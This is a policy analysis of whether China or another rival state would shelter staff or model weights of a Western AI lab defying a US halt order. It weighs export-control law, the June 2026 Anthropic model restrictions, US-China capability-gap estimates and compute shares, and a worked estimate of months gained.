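# Would China or another rival power shelter a Western AI lab that defies a halt order?

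## The question, the terms and the case to be judged

A rival power shelters an AI lab when it lets a leading developer, or some of its staff, continue their most advanced work inside its borders after another government has ordered the developer to stop that work. This has never happened. As of early December 2026, the United States, home to most of the developers in question, has issued no general order to stop. But a bill before Congress would impose one, and whoever designs such an order needs some idea of what other states, above all China, would do if a group of American AI researchers arrived and asked to keep working.

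The group in that scenario is a defecting lab, meaning a frontier lab, or part of its staff, that tries to continue abroad the work a halt order forbids. The host is the state that would let that work continue on its territory.

### What a frontier lab consists of

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the familiar Western examples. Such a lab consists of people, model weights, code, compute and money.

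The people are researchers and engineers who know how to make a very large training run work, including much that nobody has written down. The weights are the enormous set of numbers inside a model that training adjusts to improve its output. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the lab's help. The code is the software that prepares the data, spreads the training over thousands of chips and tests the result. Compute means the chips and the data centres that house them, and money pays for all of this.

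Western labs mostly keep their best weights to themselves, while Chinese developers often publish theirs. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, compares a published model to a recipe that anyone can cook at home, and a closed one to a dish available only in the restaurant. Weights are more like an endless supply of the finished dish than a recipe. Much of the knowledge needed to build the next, better model is in the code and in the heads of the staff, so it matters whether a host receives people, weights or both.

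A lab can move very little of its compute abroad. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, says the few leading labs already have most of the compute, capital and distribution. Researchers who move abroad leave all of that behind, so a defecting lab needs a foreign government to provide data centres and funding as well as residence permits.

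### What a halt order would look like

A halt order is a binding government instruction to a developer to stop training or running its most advanced AI systems. The term doesn't cover voluntary slowdowns. Anthropic, for example, has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but it can reverse that decision at any time.

The bill before Congress gives the best idea of what a statutory halt might contain. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development, which would work as the halt order. Superintelligence here means roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls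 for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would prohibit training, modifying or fine-tuning any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations (ten trillion trillion). It has no fixed end and would last until a new federal agency was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. That could take years, and a long halt gives impatient staff more reason to look abroad than a short one.

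The penalties would also give a host country leverage over the lab's staff. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected to a violation. People who had carried on abroad in breach of such a law could not easily come home, and a host would know that they depended on it.

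A halt does not require an act of Congress, though. The nearest thing to a precedent came from the executive branch on Friday 12 June 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models using export controls, the laws that require permission before goods, software or know-how leave a country. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for all its customers that night. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Fable 5 returned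 to customers on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The directive restricted access to two models but did not require Anthropic to stop training, so it falls well short of a halt order. It does show that a government can impose an order within an afternoon. Anthropic complied at once, though by its own account it had not seen the reasoning in any detail. This is only weak evidence that labs would not flee a halt order, because three weeks of lost sales are much easier to accept than the end of the company's main line of research.

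### The American debate in December 2026

President Trump opposes all of this. In September, two days after several AI chief executives asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). NPR quotes him as writing of the slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China". In late November, according to the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, he declared the United States opposed to "anything to control or stifle" the technology. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release.

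The mood in Congress is different, but it has produced no results so far. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote the bill with Representative Greg Casar, declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the President can make that declaration legally binding, and that the bill has not moved since it went to committee in September. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause at the top of her party's agenda from the first day. If the bill passed, it would still need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, placed the bill on the party's progressive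 wing when it first appeared.

The heads of the labs take positions in between, and outsiders often misread them as asking for a halt. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants Congress to legislate a slower pace. The details listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) include a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but insists on the need to keep building smarter AI.

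Some of their employees go further. More than 1,100 staff of leading AI companies signed a petition in July asking Washington to help pace the industry, and Cappelletti names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the Sanders bill outright. A whole Western lab moving to China therefore looks very unlikely, since the chief executives present themselves as the people keeping China from getting there first and a visible share of the workforce would welcome a halt. If anyone left, it would more plausibly be part of a lab. However, public statements are an unreliable guide to what people would do once an order had ended their life's work.

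A general halt order is not imminent, but it is plausible enough to plan for. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A serious accident could also shift the politics faster than any election.

### Why the host's choice matters

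If a rival takes in the lab, the work continues in a country where the halting government has no inspectors or courts. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted an international agreement to halt superintelligence, considers this one of the main ways a partial halt could fail. The team argues that few people can advance frontier AI, so if even a handful relocate to a country outside the agreement, that country's programme gains disproportionately. The team gives no figures for this, and it has an interest in the conclusion because doubts about a one-country halt strengthen the case for its treaty.

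The same text also argues that a halt by the leading country alone is "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place will catch up and then carry on. That would happen even if no researcher ever left. Since China's own developers would keep working through an American halt, the damage done by sheltering a defecting lab is only what the newcomers add: the months they save their hosts, and any ability to go further than the hosts could have gone alone.

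A halt could also lose its political support in the United States over a transfer that made little technical difference. The standard objection to an American slowdown is that China would benefit from it, and a few dozen well-known researchers working in Beijing would make that objection very hard to answer.

### What the host can choose

A state has four broad options when a lab seeks to defect to it. The first is open hosting, in which the state publicly admits the lab as an organisation. This brings the host the most publicity, but also gives the government that ordered the halt a clear target for retaliation. The second is quiet absorption, in which the state takes in individuals or technology, places them in its own institutions and denies that it is sheltering a lab. The lab then no longer exists as an organisation, an outcome the host may prefer more than the newcomers do.

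The third option is refusal, in which the host turns the group away and its members go home, stay put or try another country. In the fourth, the host hands the people back or trades them for something it wants, such as a concession on chips or the return of its own nationals. A host can also change its choice later. It can quietly absorb a team, question it for six months and then trade it, and until the trade this would look much the same from outside as real shelter. This is one reason to ask whether the team would still be working in China a year later, and not just whether China would take it in.

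The answer depends most on whether the halt binds the host. A unilateral halt binds labs in the home country or its allies but not in the host, so an American halt joined by Britain and Japan is still unilateral if the host is China. Under such a halt, the host's own developers are lawfully at work, and the lab would strengthen a programme that is already running. Sheltering the lab may well anger Washington, but it would not break any commitment the host has made.

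A joint halt is one that the host has also agreed to observe. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has argued for something similar, a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that people stay in control. Open hosting would publicly breach such an agreement, so it is very unlikely. Quiet absorption is harder to predict because it depends on why the host signed. A government that signed because it feared the technology would be importing the danger it wanted to stop. But if it signed intending to cheat, the defectors would become more valuable, since secret progress gives a bigger advantage when others have stopped. In a passage that NPR quotes, Amodei says that any agreement must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not be "militarily existential".

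The unilateral version deserves most of the attention on present evidence. Hajdari found in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. The two governments now have a dialogue on AI, but neither has proposed to the other that both stop.

### The running case

In the invented case judged here, Washington imposes a unilateral halt, and sixty staff of a US lab with a seven-month lead reach China and ask to continue their work. In version A they bring only what they know, and in version B they also bring the weights of the lab's best model. The case begins after they arrive, so it does not cover how they got out or how likely anyone would be to try.

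The lead is the number of months that the host's best developers, working at their own pace, would need to match the defecting lab's best model. Seven months is a guess, though a defensible one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly write-up of Amodei's latest essay, reports him as saying that American frontier labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He is an interested party, since he wants the export controls on China kept in place. Test scores suggest a smaller lead. Hajdari cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. But a percentage on a ranking does not convert into months, and both countries have released new models since. Rerunning the case with a lead of three months or twelve would change some of the conclusions.

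Sixty people is a small group compared with firms like Anthropic, which Amodei says has recruited thousands of candidates. It is probably large enough to include someone who understands each main stage of building a model, but too large to hide for very long.

Judging the case means answering several questions in order. What could leave the home country, and in what condition would it arrive? How many months would it save Chinese developers, given the chips they have? What would Beijing gain in propaganda and bargaining power, beyond the technology? What obstacles would the lab face in China, both from the rules it would fall under and from security services that suspect one of the sixty may be a dangle, a false defector sent by a rival's intelligence service to be recruited? What retaliation would the host risk? The answers can then be combined into probabilities for the four options. The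 last steps are to apply the same questions to other hosts (Russia, and the United States itself if the defectors were Chinese) and to ask what a halting government could do in advance to shift the odds.

No state has faced this choice, so all the evidence comes from other situations. Past cases of states taking in foreign scientists, spies and fugitives show what the hosts wanted and how they treated the people afterwards, but none of those people needed a large stock of scarce chips to be useful. Chinese laws and regulations are public and fairly specific, but they describe what officials would do by default, and a decision of this size would go to the top leadership, which can set the default aside. Past sanctions and trade disputes give some idea of how Washington might respond and how much China would tolerate. Technical estimates of what a lab's staff and model weights are worth come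 mostly from researchers with a stake in the policy debate. Governments' public statements about AI are the most plentiful evidence and probably the worst, because a state planning to absorb a lab quietly would say the same things as one planning to refuse it.

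## What could leave the home country

A defecting lab is worth to its host roughly what it manages to bring, and American law treats people, model weights, money and chips very differently. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes the fullest argument that little could get out. It considers a company that wants to move beyond Washington's reach because it is unhappy with American politics or regulation. To be independent, the company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, and the essay argues that the executive branch could stop most of that without asking Congress.

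### Why a whole company probably can't leave

The Commerce Department controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The list of controlled items already includes AI chips, and the President can change what else is on it. A company that moves its own chips to its own building overseas is legally exporting them, even though it hasn't sold them, so Commerce can refuse permission.

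The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers much of what the export rules might miss, and violating either can lead to prison. If the President finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Almost any relocation would involve some transaction of that kind, even if only a lease or a bank transfer. Redwood Research therefore expects the Act to work even against a company that left every chip behind, and to cover its money and model weights.

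The company couldn't move secretly. Hundreds or thousands of staff would have to coordinate, and the press would notice. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would need millions of chips. Any bank, cloud provider or shipping firm that helped would also be breaking the law.

The company's last resort would be to abandon everything and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks a company that did this would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres, have almost all of their AI capacity in the United States. Chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, so Washington could press them not to sell the company replacement chips. Every international bank that wants to keep doing business in America would have to turn the company away, and even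 paying salaries would become difficult.

The premises about chips and visibility look solid, because millions of chips are hard to move and easy to count. The premise about IEEPA is weaker, at least for weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Act doesn't allow controls on "informational materials", and a plaintiff has argued in court that this exemption covers one of Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether it would cover a file of weights. A court ruling against the Trump administration's tariffs has also slightly narrowed the President's powers under the Act, but Redwood Research considers that ruling irrelevant here because a ban on moving assets, unlike a tariff, is not a tax.

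A bigger limitation is that the argument is about companies. The author concedes that these measures "probably don't prevent individuals leaving with their private money", but replies that the knowledge those people take with them is probably not enough to compete with other American labs. Under a halt order, though, the other American labs would also have stopped. A host would compare the newcomers with its own developers, and researchers who could never rebuild a leading lab might still save those developers some months. A group that reached China could also use Chinese banks and data centres, though advanced chips are scarcer there. Redwood Research therefore gives good reasons to doubt that a company will reach China intact, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a group of sixty people will.

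### Whether Washington would use its powers

The obvious objection is that Washington has been relaxed about selling advanced chips to China, its rival, so it seems unlikely to go to great lengths to keep a company at home. Kahn reports a related complaint made in June by Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, that the same officials who wanted to export advanced chips to China were barring Britons from the best American models.

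Redwood Research accepts that the administration has been lenient about chip sales but argues that letting an AI company leave is different. When Nvidia sells chips abroad, the profits, jobs and tax revenue stay in America, while a departing company takes some of them with it. Officials can defend chip sales as a way to make other countries depend on American technology, but they have no similar defence for letting a headquarters go. The government can also cut off chip sales later, but it can hardly order a company to come back.

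This is a good reply for whole companies, and chip policy has tightened in the meantime. Since 19 November, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab uses. The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a defecting lab with a Chinese sponsor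 would fall under it even in a third country.

Still, the government's resolve is uneven, and it may not use every power it has. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the bureau had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. However, officials would take the flight of a famous lab far more seriously than another shipment of chips.

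### What the June order showed

The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best available evidence of how fast these powers work, though Redwood Research doesn't discuss it. The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

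Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a section of the EAR on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

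The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and to work with the government on future releases, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models but kept the right to reimpose them.

Lawyers doubt that the order was valid. People who send a prompt to a model over the internet never see its weights or code, and Commerce had long advised that using software remotely is not an export. In Rep. Liccardo's letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had skipped a consultation that the statute requires. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, eleven days after the models went offline. A halt order could well follow the same pattern, taking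 effect within hours and being considered by the courts weeks later.

These doubts matter less for a defecting lab, because they concern remote use. Rozenshtein calls model weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, and the Harvard essay agrees that giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. Such a control would also apply inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A lab with many foreign researchers would need licences for them even before anyone left the country.

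The November rule removed the control list entry that covered model weights. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced it, so little changed in practice. Without it, though, a ban on taking weights to China would probably have to come from a new letter or from the halt order itself. U.S. officials could write such a letter in an afternoon, but they would have to think of it before the weights left the country.

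### Rules that follow people abroad

Some American rules apply to people wherever they are. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what "US persons" may do for certain foreign users, and for individuals the term mainly means citizens and permanent residents. The restrictions originally covered work related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) extended them to support for foreign military intelligence. Congress has since given the bureau power over US persons' work for specific foreign military, security or intelligence services, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed using that power to cover a wider range of military and intelligence customers. Other provisions in the section stop US persons from delivering or servicing certain equipment used to make advanced chips in countries such as China.

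None of these categories covers an American who trains AI models for an ordinary Chinese company. The categories would cover the Americans among the sixty only if Beijing placed them in an institute that serves military intelligence or had them maintain machines in a chip factory. Otherwise the halt order itself would have to ban their work, and Congress would need to state clearly that the ban applied to citizens abroad.

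Knowledge is the hardest thing to control. The Export Administration Regulations cover intangible technology as well as objects, so a researcher who explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague may have exported it. Prosecutors can charge the researcher afterwards, but they can't recover the knowledge or make an arrest in Beijing. The threat of prosecution deters people who hope to return to America or who have family or property there.

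It works least well on Chinese citizens who were in America on temporary visas. Once they go home, they are no longer US persons and have an ordinary reason to be there. In June, within hours of the news, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, guessed that the order against Anthropic would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. A halt order would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

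### What is most likely to arrive

The most likely arrivals are a few individual researchers. Researchers often change employers and countries, existing law does little to stop them, and several of the first to reach China would probably be Chinese citizens going home. Some researchers would make this move even without a halt.

A team is less likely to leave. In version A of the running case, sixty people go without the weights, and American law treats them much as it would treat six. But all sixty would have to agree on a drastic step, when many people at the labs would welcome a halt, and a group that size heading for one country would attract attention before they had all left. A team of ten or fifteen is easier to imagine.

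Version B, a team with weights, comes third. Weights are easy to move physically, so the obstacles are the lab's own security and the law. Taking them without the company's consent would be theft regardless of export rules, and it would also be an export crime if the government had placed controls on them. Someone on the team would have to deliberately commit a serious crime, and the rest would have to accept being part of it. Many people who would accept a job in Beijing would refuse to take part in such a crime.

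A whole company with its chips would be the hardest thing to move, and moving one to China is close to impossible. Redwood Research's argument holds almost completely here, because the move would mean openly exporting millions of controlled chips to the country the controls are mainly meant to keep them from.

This ranking is a judgement based on legal texts and one short episode. The order seems fairly safe, but the gaps between ranks are guesses. Treating version A as several times more likely than version B is a reasonable starting point. However, an analyst in Washington might not be able to tell which had happened, because a host that had received weights would have strong reasons to keep that secret.

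## How much capability the host would gain

China's technical gain is the number of months the relocated lab would save Chinese developers. The estimate starts from how far Chinese models trail American ones, which several organisations have tried to measure.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The most careful measurements come from two government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems, and it measures the gap between Chinese and American models by finding which older American model a new Chinese one matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, performs like American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

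The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks. In one of these, a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But building a new model also takes a long chain of steps, so the larger gap may be more relevant here.

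The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests a wider range of skills. In May CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from the scoring of school exams. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than 90% of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving.

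Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. That makes the overall gap six months. The gap on cyber tasks was four months, the same as the British result on short tasks.

Other estimates are far lower, and most followed the Beijing company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible part of websites, in tests by the ranking company Arena. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks K3 has overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. In April, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*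 (Rogelberg, 2026) had already summarised Stanford's AI Index as finding that China had almost closed the performance gap.

The two institutes then tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest American models. On a benchmark that measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models reached it in 20. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that K3 is about six months behind overall, and at least four months.

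### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw any results, and included some with unpublished questions, so no developer could have trained on them. The public tests are often too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.2 and the leading American models all score 95% or more on the school mathematics competitions that CAISI uses. On a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 80%. Stanford's figure, a lead of 2.7% in test scores, can't be converted into months.

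Everyone involved also has some stake in the answer. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, and those controls would look more successful if China were far behind. Chinese developers want customers to think they have caught up. The British institute has less at stake and gets similar numbers to CAISI, though the two work closely together.

These measurements show how long Chinese developers took to match older models, and they may take longer to match the best model of the lab in the running case. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether Chinese models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A lab may also have a better model in-house than any it has released. Both points suggest a longer lead than the tests show, although Chinese firms may be holding models back too. Seven months is towards the top of the four to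 eight that the institutes measured, and it still looks like a fair guess for the lead of a lab's best unreleased work.

### Whether China has the chips

A lead in models is useful only to a host with enough computing power to run them. The usual figures for computing power come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers 500 large AI computing clusters. The United States had about 75% of their total performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. But the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and are now almost two years old. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the same shares, but it uses the same dataset, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

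The ratio may well have grown since. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the American advantage at ten to one and says it is increasing. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading clusters' performance doubles every nine months. At that rate, the largest clusters today would be about five times as powerful as those of March 2025, so China would have had to build very quickly just to keep its share.

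China can add capacity in several ways, all of them hard for outsiders to measure well. Its companies can buy Nvidia chips such as the H200 when Washington allows it, though Washington has changed its position on such sales more than once. They can also rent chips in other countries, though the November rule on foreign data centres makes renting harder. The 15% figure leaves out rented chips abroad because it is based on where the machines are, not who uses them. Smuggling adds some capacity too. Gomes cites an American case over at least $160 million worth of smuggled H100 and H200 chips, about 2% of the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the largest cluster in the world in March 2025.

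Domestic chips are the hardest to judge. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) mentions a new Alibaba chip that the company calls the most powerful in China. But a host supplying a lab would care more about how many chips its factories can make each month than about the quality of one design.

China could almost certainly run the defecting lab's model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at least one Chinese company can already train and operate a system that large. The host could also keep the model for its own researchers, which takes far fewer chips than serving millions of customers. The lab's software would need some adapting, because labs write software for particular chips and Chinese data centres may have different ones, but the sixty newcomers include people who know that software.

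Building the next model would be much harder. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so it more than doubles in seven months. The newcomers' plans for a successor would probably assume a cluster that no Chinese company has. The Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, and argues that clever methods matter less because each country soon learns or steals the other's. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, also attributes the American lead to compute. If both are right, much of a lab's lead comes from its data centres, which the sixty would have left behind.

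### The gain in months

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

gain = a(L − d) + sH

L is the lead in months, and d is the number of months until the newcomers are productive. The host's own developers close part of the gap during that time, so only L − d months are left to save. The fraction a is the share of the lead that survives the move. Once the host has caught up, s is the percentage by which the newcomers speed up its research, and H is the number of months over which they do so.

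In both versions of the running case, L is 7 months, s is 5% and H is 24 months. In version A, where the sixty bring only what they know, a is 0.5 and d is 4 months. The transferred lead is 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 1.5 months and the research speed-up is 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months, so China gains 2.7 months. In version B they also bring the weights, which work once installed, so a is 0.9 and d is 1 month. The transferred lead is 0.9 × (7 − 1) = 5.4 months and the research speed-up is still 1.2 months, so China gains 6.6 months.

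Without help, China would match the lab's best model in seven months. It would take five and a half months in version A and about seven weeks in version B.

The results depend heavily on the lead:

| Lead when the lab arrives | Version A (people only) | Version B (people and weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 months | 3.0 months |
| 7 months | 2.7 months | 6.6 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 11.1 months |

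If the lab's lead over Chinese developers is three months, the people in version A transfer nothing, because Chinese developers catch up before the newcomers start real work. A seven-month lead would also be lost if security checks kept the newcomers idle for seven months.

The other inputs are judgements, and a is probably the weakest of them. It is 0.5 in version A, assuming that about half of a lab's lead is in its people's heads. If compute explains most of the lead, 0.2 might be closer, and the gain would fall to 1.8 months. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that researchers who move take tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which questions are most useful to pursue. Knowing which expensive experiments failed would be especially valuable in a country short of chips.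 In version B, the main effect of a chip shortage would be to lower a. If China could run the model for only a few teams and a were 0.6, the gain would be 4.8 months.

A 5% speed-up is a lot to expect from sixty people. About 25,700 researchers wrote papers for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and roughly 41% of them, or about 10,500, work in China. Sixty is 0.6% of that number, so each newcomer would have to contribute as much as eight or nine of these authors to produce a 5% speed-up. That is conceivable, because most of the authors have never worked on a frontier model and all the newcomers have. Chinese developers also publish more of their methods than American ones, so what the sixty taught one company could spread to others. But adding researchers doesn't speed up research much when it is waiting for chips. If s were zero, the gains would be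 1.5 months in version A and 5.4 in version B.

Chinese officials seem to think that a team of this size matters. According to The Business Times' *归国者* ("The Returnees"), when the AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore, regulators considered that it had harmed the national interest by taking 40 core technical staff and related data with it. The government would presumably also see some value in gaining 60 people, even if the newcomers are harder to trust.

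### What China would get anyway

China already learns from American labs in several ways, so the formula should count only what a defecting lab adds. This adjustment belongs in a and s, because some of what the newcomers know would have reached China without them. The other sources should not be subtracted from the lead, because Chinese developers were already reading American papers, copying American models and hiring from American companies when AISI and CAISI measured the gap, and the seven months already reflect this.

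Published research is the least important overlap, because Chinese developers can already read any paper that an American lab publishes and need little help to understand it. The newcomers would be valuable for what their lab never published. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), China presented more papers than the United States at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. In March 2026 the conference briefly appeared to bar Chinese institutions under American sanctions, and Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott even after the organisers had apologised. Boycotts make it harder for scientists to meet, but the papers remain public.

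Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a bigger source. The new model picks up some of the older one's abilities without its developer having to work out how they arose. American officials and companies often accuse Chinese developers of doing this without permission. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a suggestion by the security company Graphistry that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but this is unproven. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and expects it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Distillation could help explain why Chinese models do better on public tests than on new ones.

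How a halt would affect distillation depends on the wording of the order. If American labs had to stop training but could keep selling access to their existing models, Chinese developers could go on copying those models, and the weights in version B would add less. If the labs also had to switch their models off, a stolen set of weights would be the only source left, and its new owners could query the model as often as they liked without anyone in America cutting them off. An order that covers running models as well as training them therefore slows China's efforts to catch up but makes the weights more valuable to it.

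Recruitment overlaps most with version A, and the best-known figure about it is easy to misread. In October, *The New York Times* reported that about thirty Chinese researchers were working on AI in the United States in 2025 for every one who had made the opposite journey. The same sentence appears in The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* instead describes the one as a researcher who moved from the United States to China, which makes the figure sound like a count of people leaving America.

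The source is Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of more than 10,000 NeurIPS authors. Its equivalent figure for 2022 means that there were 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. The ratio compares two groups living abroad in the same year. It doesn't count moves made during that year, and as Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài* points out, the study doesn't show when anyone moved. Origin here means the country of a person's first degree. Someone with a first degree from China who earned a doctorate in California and then returned to China counts as a Chinese-origin researcher in China, so the ratio excludes them.

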